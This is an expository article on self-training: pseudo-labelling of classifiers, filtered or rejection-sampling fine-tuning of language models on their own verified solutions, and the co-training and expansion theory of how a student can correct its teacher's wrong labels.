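# Self-training theory and fine-tuning on a model's own filtered solutions

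## Pseudo-labels, rejection sampling and expert iteration

Self-training is a family of machine-learning methods in which a model trains on labels or outputs that it, or an earlier version of it, produced. Researchers first applied it to classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, because it let them use large amounts of unlabelled data. Developers of large language models now use a similar loop on tasks whose results can be checked, such as mathematics and programming. They have the model write many solutions to each question, discard the ones that fail a check, and train the model further on the rest. This loop has several names, including rejection-sampling fine-tuning and expert iteration, and filtered fine-tuning is a general term for all of them.

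The theory of self-training with pseudo-labels gives conditions under which a classifier becomes more accurate than the labels it trained on, and describes how self-training can instead make errors permanent. How much of this applies to language models fine-tuned on their own filtered solutions depends on how well the parts of the two procedures match.

### Self-training of classifiers

Suppose people have marked 1,000 e-mails as spam or not spam, and a million more sit unmarked. Self-training uses both sets:

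1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Run it on the unlabelled examples. Where its score for a class passes a threshold, attach that class to the example as a pseudolabel, a predicted label that later training treats as true.
3. Move the pseudolabelled examples into the training set and leave the others unlabelled.
4. Train a new classifier on the enlarged set and return to step 2. Stop when the unlabelled pool is empty or nothing in it passes the threshold.

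The classifier that predicts the labels is called the pseudolabeler, or teacher, and the one that trains on them is called the student. Scudder analysed a pattern-recognition machine of this kind in 1965. In 1995 Yarowsky used the loop to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words, starting from a few seed examples. Lee applied it to deep neural networks in 2013 under the name pseudo-label, using the class with the highest predicted probability as the training target.

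In the general form that Amini, Feofanov and colleagues give in *Self-Training* (2022), a survey of the field, the student $h$ minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(h(x_i),y_i)\;+\;\frac{\gamma}{|\tilde X|}\sum_{(x,\tilde y)\in \tilde X}\ell(h(x),\tilde y)\;+\;\lambda\lVert h\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the average error on the $m$ labelled examples, the second is the average error against the pseudolabels $\tilde y$ on the set $\tilde X$, and the third penalises complicated classifiers. The number $\gamma$ sets how much the pseudolabels count, and it applies equally to right and wrong ones.

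Amini and colleagues note that if the teacher labels everything at once, the student performs exactly like the teacher, so any gain depends on which examples the confidence threshold admits first. A low threshold lets in wrong labels. A very high one relies on confidence scores that the small labelled sample may have biased. Some methods set the threshold at the average score for a class, some take a fixed share of the most confident examples and enlarge it each round, and some choose the value that minimises a bound on the error rate among the examples they label. All of them assume that the classifier errs mostly near its decision boundary and that the true boundary runs through regions where examples are sparse. Unlabelled data do not help when the distribution of inputs is unrelated to the labels.

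### Filtered fine-tuning

In the language-model version, the input is a question and the label is a written solution. A verifier selects which solutions to keep. It may be an answer key, a set of unit tests, a proof checker, another model, or the model itself.

1. For each question, sample $k$ solutions from the current model, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Run the verifier on every solution.
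3. Discard the rejected ones. Most developers also remove near-duplicates and cap the number of solutions per question.
4. Fine-tune a model on the accepted solutions, that is, adjust its parameters to raise the probability of each one given its question.
5. Stop, or return to step 1 with the new model.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, write the loop down exactly. Let $\pi_t(a\mid q)$ be the probability that the model at round $t$ gives solution $a$ to question $q$, and let $\alpha_t(q)$ be the acceptance rate, the probability that a sampled solution to $q$ passes. With unlimited samples and a flexible enough model, one round produces

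$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid q)=\frac{\pi_t(a\mid q)\,\mathbf 1[a\text{ passes}]}{\alpha_t(q)} .$$

The new model is the old one conditioned on passing the check. The probability of every accepted solution grows by the same factor, so clumsy or luckily correct solutions gain proportionally as much as elegant ones. In practice, a single round does not make every answer acceptable, although the formula implies that it would. Real loops draw a finite number of samples. If a question has acceptance rate $\alpha$, the chance that $k$ samples include at least one accepted solution is $1-(1-\alpha)^k$. At an acceptance rate of 1%, this chance is about 4% with four samples and about 63% with a hundred.

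Easy questions are overrepresented in the training set for the same reason. Without a cap on examples per question, a question the model solves 90% of the time supplies nine times as many examples as one it solves 10% of the time.

Filtered fine-tuning is closely related to reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that filtering approximates a standard reinforcement-learning update in which a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so failed attempts contribute nothing to the gradient. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) derives the procedure from expectation-maximization, a statistical method that here alternates between reweighting samples by their reward and refitting the model to them. Filtered fine-tuning is simpler to run on large models than online reinforcement learning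 because it collects a whole batch of samples from a frozen model before training, rather than continuing to sample from the model as it changes.

### The main variants

Expert iteration comes from board games. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a neural network, the apprentice, to play Hex by imitating an expert, a tree search that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move. The trained network then guided the search, which made the expert stronger and gave the next apprentice better moves to imitate. The guided search won 97% of games against the plain search, while a plain search with twice as many simulations won 56%. The gap between apprentice and expert limits how much the apprentice can improve in one round.

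For language models, the expert is usually repeated sampling plus a verifier, though some systems search more extensively. The theorem prover in *Compile to Compress* (2026) uses the compiler's output to revise its last failed proof until the proof passes or the budget runs out. The successful sequences become training data.

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) samples one chain of reasoning per question and keeps the chains that reach the right answer. When the model fails a question, STaR adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, asks for reasoning that leads to it, and trains on that reasoning with the hint removed. Zelikman and colleagues found that without this step, the loop stops once the model solves no new training questions. In preliminary trials, Singh and colleagues found that the hints led to many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

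Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in the strict sense, is one round with no search or hints. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sampled 100 solutions to each school-mathematics question, dropped those with wrong answers or wrong arithmetic, and kept one for each distinct list of equations. A 7-billion-parameter model produced about 53 correct solutions per question, of which only about five were distinct. The number of distinct solutions predicted the benefit better than the raw count did.

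ReST-EM, Singh and colleagues' method, repeats such rounds. It draws 32 solutions per mathematics problem or 64 per programming problem and keeps at most ten. Repeating rounds seems to help slightly more than adding data alone. On a mathematics benchmark, one round with three times the samples reached 40.3%, against 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Schröder (2026) made a similar comparison in *The Frontier Must Grow*, using a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote its own programming exercises and trained on the interpreter's answers to them. The model scored 16.7% on a fresh exam after three rounds and 14.6% after a single fit on the same amount of data, a difference Schröder reports as inconclusive.

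### Restarting from the base model or continuing from the last one

Each round of training can start from the original model, so that only the data carry over between rounds, or from the latest model. STaR and ReST-EM return to the original model each round, while ReST, the method that ReST-EM simplified, continues training the latest one. The original version of expert iteration trained each apprentice from scratch and discarded the games from earlier rounds, while its online version pooled the data from all rounds.

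Direct comparisons favour restarting from the base model, but there are few of them. When Singh and colleagues tried both approaches on programming problems, the two did about equally well on the benchmark they trained for, but the restarted model did substantially better on a different one. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025), models that started from an already fine-tuned checkpoint performed on average 96% as well as those that started from the base. The usual explanation is overfitting, in which a model trained for several rounds on one narrow task loses some of the broad abilities it began with. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) gives a limited example of this. It trains one small set of added weights over two rounds to handle streaming conversations, and in the first round further training improved streaming but reduced ordinary turn-by-turn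 accuracy.

Developers differ on whether to continue training the latest model or restart from the pretrained checkpoint. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) continue from the latest model while teaching it to shorten formal proofs. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) describe large models whose developers used one model to build data and then trained the final one from the pretrained checkpoint. Restarting removes any damage earlier rounds did to the weights, but wrong solutions that the verifier accepted remain in the data.

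### What is in use in 2026

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning as a standard method for training agents, models that work through many steps with tools. Recent systems often combine it with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) placed a round of rejection sampling and fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning, and *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* follows the same order with four samples per question. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model for images and text over four rounds, in which verified answers from the latest reinforcement-learning model were added to the next fine-tuning set. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a system for weather reporting, is trained with filtered fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or both in sequence. The 4-billion-parameter model produced usable solutions in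 31.7% of attempts and the 27-billion-parameter model in 55.0%; the developers kept at most two per question.

Expert iteration remains common in formal mathematics, where a proof checker can judge proofs almost perfectly. *OptProver* (2026) reports the largest gain in the first round and smaller gains afterwards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses a pipeline that does not centre on filtering. It trains specialist models by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then merges them by training one student to match the specialists' word-by-word probabilities on solutions the student writes itself.

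The term "rejection sampling finetuning" can also refer to distillation. *Marathoner* (2026) uses it for training Qwen3.5-9B on 40,820 successful task records written by Kimi K3, a much larger model. Because the student learns from a stronger model, its improvement is not evidence about what a model can gain from its own output.

### How the parts correspond

| Part | Self-training of a classifier | Filtered fine-tuning |
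|---|---|---|
| What the loop starts from | A classifier trained on a small labelled set | A pretrained model, often with some worked examples |
| Input | An unlabelled example | A question |
| Output used as a target | A label from a short fixed list | A solution, one of countless possible texts, many of them correct |
| Filter | A confidence threshold | A verifier |
| Nothing passes the filter | The classifier abstains and the example stays unlabelled | The question has no accepted solution and drops out |
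| Student | A new classifier, trained on true labels and pseudolabels | The base model or the latest model, fine-tuned on accepted solutions |

Abstention and failure both remove hard cases from the training data, sometimes in large numbers. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), eight samples for each of 6,000 prompts yielded an accepted solution for only 31.87% of the prompts. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the accepted solutions scored 0.211 on the test set, down from 0.237. The absence of the other two thirds of the prompts may be only part of the cause.

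The main difference is whether the filter depends on the model being trained. A classifier's confidence comes from the same parameters as its prediction, so a confident mistake passes the threshold. An answer key or a test suite can reject that mistake because it relies on facts outside the model. When the model itself is the verifier, this advantage disappears and filtered fine-tuning comes much closer to classical self-training.

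Two experiments show how much self-training can depend on the filter. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) trained the model GLM-4.6 on its own task records for 1,181 queries. Its average score across five benchmarks fell from 0.405 to 0.205 without filtering and rose to 0.421 with it, so the filter's main benefit was preventing a drop in performance. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) used a small task in which a learner had to recover a hidden generating rule. Training on self-generated evidence left accuracy at about 0.54, and adding an independent verifier raised it to 0.99.

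### Where an improvement can come from

A result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes any success of self-training look odd. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $Z$ cannot carry more information about $X$ than $Y$ does. Let $T$ be the truth about some set of questions, $M$ a model, and $M'$ a model trained on nothing but the output of $M$. Then

$$I(T;M')\le I(T;M),$$

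where $I$ measures the information that one quantity carries about another. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, raise the puzzle for models that improve without outside feedback, and Liu and colleagues raise it for verified loops. There are three ways out.

The verifier is one source of new information. If its verdicts depend on the truth, $M'$ no longer depends on the truth through $M$ alone, and the inequality limits $M'$ only to the information about the truth that $M$ and the verdicts contain together. Each verdict conveys at most one bit. For a question with an acceptance rate of 1%, the average is about 0.08 bits per sample, because nearly every verdict is a predictable rejection.

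A student classifier can also use structure in the data to correct its teacher's errors, because the way the many real inputs cluster can reveal which labels are wrong. If the teacher mislabels one spam message among hundreds of near-copies that it labels correctly, a student that must treat similar messages alike will tend to correct the error. The theory formalizes this with an assumption called expansion, which is roughly that every small group of examples in a class has a much larger neighbourhood.

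The remaining possibility is that the model already contains the knowledge but its outputs rarely reflect it. For example, a model might give the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. Most of its sampled answers are wrong, but its most frequent answer is always right. Training it to give that answer every time would raise accuracy from 40% to 100% without adding any information. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening and describe the gain as computational, because finding a model's most probable response can be intractable even though computing the probability of a given response is easy. Sharpening also entrenches errors wherever the most frequent answer is wrong.

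In a verified loop, the verifier can choose only among solutions that the model samples, so a rise in accuracy does not by itself show how much of the gain is new ability and how much the model could already do on a good attempt. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) examined this with a program-writing model and a free automatic check. Over two rounds, the share of tasks that the model solved in at least one of eight attempts kept rising, and the number of distinct working programs per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05. According to the paper's title, however, training amplified the model's ability but the gains did not compound over repeated rounds.

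## Expansion: how a student can correct its teacher's wrong labels

A student that treats similar inputs alike can correct some of its teacher's wrong labels, such as the one on the spam message whose near-copies were labelled correctly. The theory behind this developed from an earlier method that trained two classifiers on two different descriptions of the same examples.

### Co-training with two views

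Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, wanted to find certain kinds of pages on university websites, such as faculty home pages. A program can judge a page by the words on it or by the words in the links that point to it. Blum and Mitchell called these two sets of words views, and assumed that either view alone was enough to classify every page correctly, given enough labelled examples.

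Co-training starts with one classifier for each view, both trained on a small labelled set. Each then labels new pages for the other. A link with the words "my advisor" probably leads to a faculty page, so the link classifier can label that page as faculty. The text classifier can then learn from the page which words faculty pages contain. The text classifier's labels improve the link classifier in the same way.

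To prove that this works, Blum and Mitchell assumed that the views are independent given the label. For example, among faculty pages, the words in the links carry no information about the words on the page. Under this assumption, co-training can improve a classifier that is only slightly better than chance to any desired accuracy, using only unlabelled examples. The only other requirement is an algorithm that can learn the task from labels with random errors.

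A short calculation shows why independence is so powerful. Suppose there are two classes. Within one of them, the teacher, which sees only links, mislabels a share $\alpha<1/2$ of the pages, and the student, which sees only text, has a true error of $e$. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Because their errors are independent, the rate of disagreement is

$$d=e(1-\alpha)+(1-e)\alpha=\alpha+(1-2\alpha)e,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e=\frac{d-\alpha}{1-2\alpha}.$$

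The student's disagreement with the teacher cannot fall below $\alpha$, and it reaches $\alpha$ only when the student makes no mistakes. Training the student to match the faulty labels as closely as possible therefore drives its true error to zero. If the teacher is wrong on 10% of pages and the student disagrees with it on 14%, the student is wrong on 5%.

Real views are rarely independent. For instance, a physicist's page probably attracts more links that mention physics than a historian's does. Blum and Mitchell pointed out that independence is a strong assumption. If it holds, only four ways of labelling the pages are consistent across both views: the correct one, its exact reverse, all positive and all negative. A slight initial bias towards the correct labelling is then enough to pick it out.

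They also described the problem as a graph, which led to a weaker assumption. Each possible page text is a point on the left, each possible set of link words is a point on the right, and each page is a line joining its text to its link words. Pages with the same text or the same link words must have the same label, so all the pages in a connected piece of the graph share a label, and one labelled page is enough to label the rest. How well labels spread depends on how densely the lines connect the points.

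### From independence to expansion

Six years later Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced independence with a condition on these connections. Their analysis deals with one class, the positive examples. At any stage, each classifier is confident that some of them are positive and has no opinion on the rest. The positive examples are $\varepsilon$-expanding if, whatever the two confident sets are,

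$$\Pr(\text{exactly one is confident})\;\ge\;\varepsilon\,\min\{\Pr(\text{both are confident}),\;\Pr(\text{neither is confident})\}.$$

In co-training, each classifier can learn only from examples on which the other is confident and it is not. If there are almost no such examples, co-training stalls. The expansion condition is therefore close to necessary, although a few sets can fail to expand without harm if co-training never produces them.

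Strongly dependent views can still satisfy it. Suppose the positive examples fill a box in $d$ dimensions, and the second view of each example is the same point as the first with one randomly chosen coordinate drawn again. The views are nearly identical, yet the examples expand with $\varepsilon$ on the order of $1/d$. Balcan and colleagues proved that co-training then reaches a final error of $\varepsilon_{\text{fin}}$ in

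$$O\!\left(\frac1\varepsilon\log\frac1{\varepsilon_{\text{fin}}}+\frac1\varepsilon\cdot\frac1{\rho_{\text{init}}}\right)$$

rounds, where $\rho_{\text{init}}$ is the probability that at least one classifier is confident about an example at the start. The result also explains why co-training runs in rounds. With independent views a single round would do, because even a tiny confident set in one view is linked to nearly all of the other.

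The proof assumes less about the data but much more about the classifiers, which must never be "confident but wrong". Most practical classifiers do not meet this requirement, though a few simple algorithms do. For example, if the positive examples fill a box, a learner can output the smallest box that contains the positives it has seen.

Balcan and colleagues gave only a rough analysis of what happens when classifiers do make confident mistakes. They assumed that a small share $\eta$ of the links lead to examples of the other class. At first, the confident set doubles about every $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, and the share of it that is truly positive falls slowly. Once the set covers most of the positives, that share drops quickly because most of the examples left to add are negative. The process never removes a wrong label once a classifier has assigned it.

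### Neighbourhoods, expansion and separation

The analysis by Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* needs only one view and allows the teacher to be confidently wrong. It uses a nearby example, such as a slightly altered photograph, in place of the second view.

The definitions build on one another:

- The transformation set $\mathcal B(x)$ contains every point within a small distance $r$ of $x$ or of an augmented copy of $x$, such as a cropped or recoloured version of an image.
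- Two examples are neighbours if their transformation sets overlap. The neighbourhood $\mathcal N(V)$ of a set $V$ contains all the neighbours of its members.
- A class $i$, with examples distributed as $P_i$, satisfies $(a,c)$-expansion if every set $V$ with $P_i(V)\le a$ has

$$P_i(\mathcal N(V))\ge\min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}.$$

With $a=0.1$ and $c=6$, for example, any group that makes up 1% of the dog photographs must have a neighbourhood that contains at least 6% of them, and any group that makes up 10% must have one that contains at least 60%. This must hold for every possible group. An isolated cluster, such as drawings of dogs among photographs, would violate the condition because the drawings' neighbours would all be other drawings.

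Expansion helps only if neighbourhoods rarely cross the borders between classes, which is what separation requires. Let $R_{\mathcal B}(G)$ be the inconsistency of a classifier $G$, the probability that an example $x$ has some point in $\mathcal B(x)$ to which $G$ gives a different label than it gives $x$. Separation requires that the true labelling $G^\star$ has an inconsistency of at most $\mu$, a small number, so for almost every example, no allowed change alters its true class.

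There is a trade-off between the two assumptions. A larger radius or stronger augmentation makes neighbourhoods bigger, which raises $c$, but going too far also raises $\mu$. For example, recolouring a photograph of a dog doesn't change its correct label, but rotating a handwritten 6 far enough turns it into a 9.

### The guarantee

Let $G_{\text{pl}}$ be the teacher, or pseudolabeler, and let $\operatorname{Err}$ be the probability that a classifier's label is wrong. Wei and colleagues choose the student $G$ that minimises

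$$\mathcal L(G)=\frac{c+1}{c-1}\Pr\big(G(x)\ne G_{\text{pl}}(x)\big)+\frac{2c}{c-1}R_{\mathcal B}(G)-\operatorname{Err}(G_{\text{pl}}).$$

The first term penalises the student for departing from the pseudolabels, and the second penalises it for predicting different labels for neighbouring inputs. The last term does not depend on the student, so minimising the objective does not require knowing the teacher's error.

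Their main theorem on pseudolabels, Theorem 4.3, assumes that the teacher's error is below 1/3 in every class and that every set up to the size of the teacher's worst class error expands by a factor of more than 3. Write $\bar a$ for that worst class error and $\bar c$ for the expansion factor of the data. The factor that enters the formulas is $c=\min\{1/\bar a,\bar c\}$. With separation as well, every minimiser $\hat G$ satisfies

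$$\operatorname{Err}(\hat G)\;\le\;\frac{2}{c-1}\operatorname{Err}(G_{\text{pl}})+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu .$$

If the teacher is wrong on 10% of every class and $c=6$, the student's error is at most $\tfrac25\times10\%+\tfrac{12}{5}\mu$, or 4% plus $2.4\mu$. Apart from the separation term, $2.4\mu$, the student's error is at least 60% lower than the teacher's, with no new true labels.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the teacher gets worse, partly because $c$ cannot exceed $1/\bar a$. For data that expand sixfold and classes that are perfectly separated ($\mu=0$), the formula gives these limits:

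| Teacher's error in every class | Value of $c$ | Limit on the student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 2% |
| 10% | 6 | 4% |
| 20% | 5 | 10% |
| 30% | 3.33 | 25.7% |

Wei and colleagues state the result for one round, but the student can serve as the next teacher if it meets the same conditions in every class. With $c=6$, each round then turns an error of $e$ into at most $0.4e+2.4\mu$. If $\mu$ is 0.1% and the starting error is 10%, the upper bound falls to 4.24%, then 1.94%, and approaches $4\mu$, or 0.4%. More rounds remove the teacher's original mistakes but not the errors that come from overlap between the classes.

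### Why keeping a wrong label costs more than it saves

The proof counts disagreements. The idea is easiest to see for a perfectly consistent student, which always gives neighbours the same label, that also agrees with the pseudolabels at least as often as the true labels do. Suppose the teacher mislabels a share $m$ of the examples in one class. Let $V$ be the set of examples in that class that both student and teacher get wrong, and let $v$ be its share of the class.

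1. By expansion, the neighbourhood of $V$ makes up at least $cv$ of the class.
2. At most $m$ of the class has wrong pseudolabels, so at least $cv-m$ of it consists of neighbours of $V$ with correct pseudolabels.
3. The student is consistent, so it gives these neighbours the same wrong labels that it gives the members of $V$. It therefore disagrees with a correct pseudolabel on each of them.
4. The student also disagrees with the teacher wherever it corrects a wrong pseudolabel, which accounts for another $m-v$.
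5. Altogether, the student disagrees with the pseudolabels on at least $(cv-m)+(m-v)=(c-1)v$ of the class.

The true labels differ from the pseudolabels only on the teacher's mistakes, a fraction $m$ of the class. The student disagrees with the pseudolabels on no more than that, so $(c-1)v\le m$, which gives $v\le m/(c-1)$. If $m=10\%$ and $c=6$, the teacher mislabels 10% of the class, and the student leaves at most 2% of the class uncorrected.

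The student may also make new mistakes on a share $w$ of the examples, all of which the teacher labelled correctly. It disagrees with the teacher on these and on the $m-v$ that it corrected, so $w+m-v\le m$, and therefore $w\le v$. The new mistakes add at most another 2%. The bound $2/(c-1)$ has a 2 because it allows equal amounts for the mistakes that the student inherited and those that it introduced.

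A real student is not perfectly consistent, and each inconsistent example can break a link between a wrong label and the correct labels around it. The full proof therefore includes a penalty for inconsistency in the score $\mathcal L(G)$ and shows that $\operatorname{Err}(G)\le\mathcal L(G)$ for every classifier $G$. The true labelling scores at most $\frac{2}{c-1}\operatorname{Err}(G_{\text{pl}})+\frac{2c}{c-1}\mu$. The minimiser of $\mathcal L$ scores no higher than the true labelling, so its error is also within this bound, which proves the theorem.

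The same inequality shows what stops the student from simply copying the teacher. An exact copy never disagrees with the pseudolabels, so the inequality becomes $\operatorname{Err}(G_{\text{pl}})\le\frac{2c}{c-1}R_{\mathcal B}(G_{\text{pl}})-\operatorname{Err}(G_{\text{pl}})$, which rearranges to

$$R_{\mathcal B}(G_{\text{pl}})\;\ge\;\frac{c-1}{c}\operatorname{Err}(G_{\text{pl}}).$$

In the example, a teacher with a 10% error must be inconsistent on at least 8.3% of all inputs. A student that copies it therefore scores at least 10%, while the true labelling scores at most 4% plus $2.4\mu$. Without the consistency penalty, the copy would have the lowest possible score because it fits the pseudolabels perfectly. The theorem therefore does not cover plain self-training, which only fits pseudolabels.

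### Why the factor must exceed three

The student can inherit errors on a share $m/(c-1)$ of the examples and add as many again, for a total of $2m/(c-1)$. This total is smaller than $m$ only when $c$ is above 3. At exactly 3, the bound guarantees only that the student is no worse than its teacher. The limit of 1/3 on the teacher's error follows from the same requirement, because a neighbourhood cannot be larger than the whole class, so a set that makes up a third of the class can expand at most threefold.

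The factor of 3 is needed because the pseudolabels may be wrong in the most damaging places. Wei and colleagues also proved a theorem for learning without a teacher, in which the student must divide the inputs into consistent groups, none of them too small. Any expansion factor above 1 is then enough, although sets of up to half of each class must expand. The error is at most $\max\{c/(c-1),2\}\,\mu$, which does not depend on teacher error. Such a student can separate the classes but cannot name them, so it would still need a few true labels to match each group to its class.

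Simple distributions can satisfy the stricter condition. Wei and colleagues considered classes shaped like round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions. With neighbourhoods of a suitable small radius, sets of up to half a class expand by a factor of 1.5. Tripling the radius makes sets of up to 16% of a class expand sixfold, which is enough for a teacher whose error is below 16% in every class. The same holds for curved and folded versions of these clouds if the folding does not stretch or squeeze distances too much. Earlier analyses of self-training mainly covered linear classifiers and nearly Gaussian data.

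### Expansion in the population but not in the sample

Expansion is an assumption about the population, meaning all the inputs that could occur. It almost never holds for a training set. In the Gaussian example, typical distances between sampled points stay roughly constant as the dimension $d$ grows, while the radius that defines a neighbourhood shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. With high probability, no two training examples are neighbours, so a method that passed labels only between neighbours in the training set could not spread any labels.

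The theorem still holds with a finite sample because the student is a neural network with a limited number of parameters rather than a table of stored examples. Training makes the student consistent around each point it sees. If the margin is wide enough, standard generalisation results imply that it is also consistent around most unseen points, including the chains of unseen images that connect one training example to another. The gap between its inconsistency on the sample and in the population shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ unlabelled examples, with a constant that depends on the size of the weights and on the margin. For older nearest-neighbour methods, the number of examples needed grew exponentially with the dimension.

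The dependence on margins is also a weakness. The guarantee weakens when the student is less consistent on inputs outside the training set, and the theorem does not guarantee that ordinary training will find the minimiser of $\mathcal L$.

### Tests on images

Wei and colleagues used BigGAN, a network that can generate unlimited images, to examine a population directly. They trained a classifier on 1,000 generated images from each of ten groups, such as dogs, trucks and fungi, and it reached 93.74% accuracy. They then took 200 fresh images per group and searched the generator's whole output for a similar image that the classifier got wrong. For 20% of the images, they found one within a distance equivalent to changing each pixel by 0.024 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

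The misclassified images, which make up 6.26% of the population, therefore have a neighbourhood of about 20%, or 3.2 times their own size. That is just above the required factor of 3, but it describes the whole set of mistakes, while the theorem requires every subset of it to expand. If every subset expanded by a factor of 3.2, the formula would limit the error to at most 5.7% before counting the separation term.

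Self-training did somewhat better than that. The classifier labelled 10,000 more images per group, and a student trained on those labels with a consistency penalty reached 95.69% accuracy (4.31% error). The student also correctly labelled 67% of the misclassified neighbours that the search had found, though none of them had been in the training data. It corrected those close to their original image more often than those further away. This pattern is the paper's most direct evidence that correct neighbours repair wrong labels.

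A separate experiment used classifiers trained on one set of images to label another. The figures are accuracies in per cent on the second set:

| Training | Handwritten digits to house numbers | Handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds | STL-10 to CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 35.8 | 57.3 | 58.7 |
| Student, pseudolabels only | 38.3 | 60.7 | 62.0 |
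| Student, with consistency penalty | 41.7 | 79.8 | 62.3 |
| Student, with all components | 46.8 | 93.8 | 67.0 |
| Consistency and confident predictions, no pseudolabels | 20.6 | 28.9 | 67.6 |

The student with all components also had a penalty for small margins and could ignore the pseudolabels that fitted worst. Most of the figures come from single runs, and each is the best accuracy reached during training. The consistency penalty helped in all six transfers that Wei and colleagues tried. It added 19 percentage points for digits on coloured backgrounds but only 0.3 for photographs of objects.

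All three teachers in the table were wrong on more than a third of the images, so the theorem does not cover them, but their students still improved. Students also improved when trained on pseudolabels alone, without an explicit consistency penalty. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient for correction but not necessary. One likely reason is that neural networks tend to give similar inputs similar labels even when the training objective does not require it.

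### Teachers that abstain

In practice, many teachers label only some of the data. Wei and colleagues' theorem can handle this only by counting every unlabelled example as a mistake, so the teacher must label more than two thirds of each class. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, removed this limit by dividing the student's task into pseudolabel correction, which means being more accurate than the teacher on the examples the teacher labelled, and coverage expansion, which means being accurate on the rest.

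The running example is a teacher that sorts film reviews with a crude rule. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and gives no label otherwise. The rule labels only 6% of the reviews in a standard IMDb collection.

How a student represents text strongly affects what it learns from this rule. Lang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on word counts, and it learned the rule exactly. It matched the teacher's accuracy on the covered reviews, called every other review negative, and scored 50.1% overall. They then trained the same kind of classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. With the same faulty labels, it scored 81.8%, compared with 89.4% for a classifier trained on true labels. The SentenceBERT student cannot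 easily single out two words, so it cannot reproduce the rule's mistakes without making others.

The theory expresses this by requiring expansion only from sets that the student could produce, such as the set of reviews that some classifier of its type gets right. It also measures expansion between two parts of a class. For a pair of sets $A$ and $B$, expansion with factor $c$ means that if a subset $U$ takes up a share $p$ of $B$, its neighbours take up more than $cp$ of $A$. Subsets below a minimum size $q$ are exempt. Blum and Mitchell's independent views provide a factor of 1, which is high on this scale, so factors here are not comparable with the factor of 3 in Wei and colleagues' theorem.

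For pseudolabel correction, $A$ contains the wrongly labelled examples of a class and $B$ the correctly labelled ones. Let $\alpha$ be the teacher's error on the covered part of the class, $d$ the student's rate of disagreement with the teacher there, and $\rho$ the share of those examples on which the student is inconsistent. If the student fits the labels well enough to qualify, then

$$\text{student's error}\;\le\;d+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac32c\right)+\frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho .$$

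Without expansion, the best guarantee is that the error is at most $d+\alpha$. Expansion lowers this bound because correctly labelled examples that the student gets right have neighbours that the teacher got wrong, and a consistent student gets those right too. With $\alpha=d=10\%$, $c=0.8$ and perfect consistency, the bound is 8%, so the student must be more accurate than its teacher.

The corresponding theorem for coverage expansion requires unlabelled examples to have neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled examples. With $c=1$, $q=0$ and perfect consistency, its error bound becomes $(d-\alpha)/(1-2\alpha)$, which is the formula for independent views. Co-training is therefore a special case in which two examples are neighbours if they look the same in the student's view.

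### Consistency on average

Wei and colleagues count an example as inconsistent if even one point in its transformation set gets a different label. This requires adversarial robustness, which ordinary neural networks rarely have, because one can usually find a small change that flips the label. Yet in practice students improve on their teachers without special training against such changes.

Lang and colleagues therefore count how many neighbours the student labels differently. An example is $\eta$-robust if the student gives a randomly chosen neighbour a different label with probability at most $\eta$. If the student labels a random example and a random neighbour of it differently with probability $\gamma$, then at most a fraction $\gamma/\eta$ of examples are not $\eta$-robust. If $\gamma$ is 1%, at least 90% of examples are 0.1-robust, even if every example has some neighbour with a different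 label.

If the student only has to be consistent on average, the data must satisfy a stronger expansion condition. A set's neighbourhood must stay large even after a fraction $\eta$ of its links, weighted by probability, is removed. Otherwise most of the expansion could depend on a few rare links, and the student might be inconsistent on exactly those.

### Measuring expansion on film reviews

Checking that every subset of a dataset expands is computationally intractable. Lang and colleagues considered only the sets that a student can produce, and proved that if the students are simple enough, expansion measured on a moderate sample is close to expansion in the population. Finding the set that expands least is still too hard to do exactly, so they trained the student five times on different random parts of the data and measured the expansion of the set that each run produced. They took the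 lowest value, though the true minimum could be lower.

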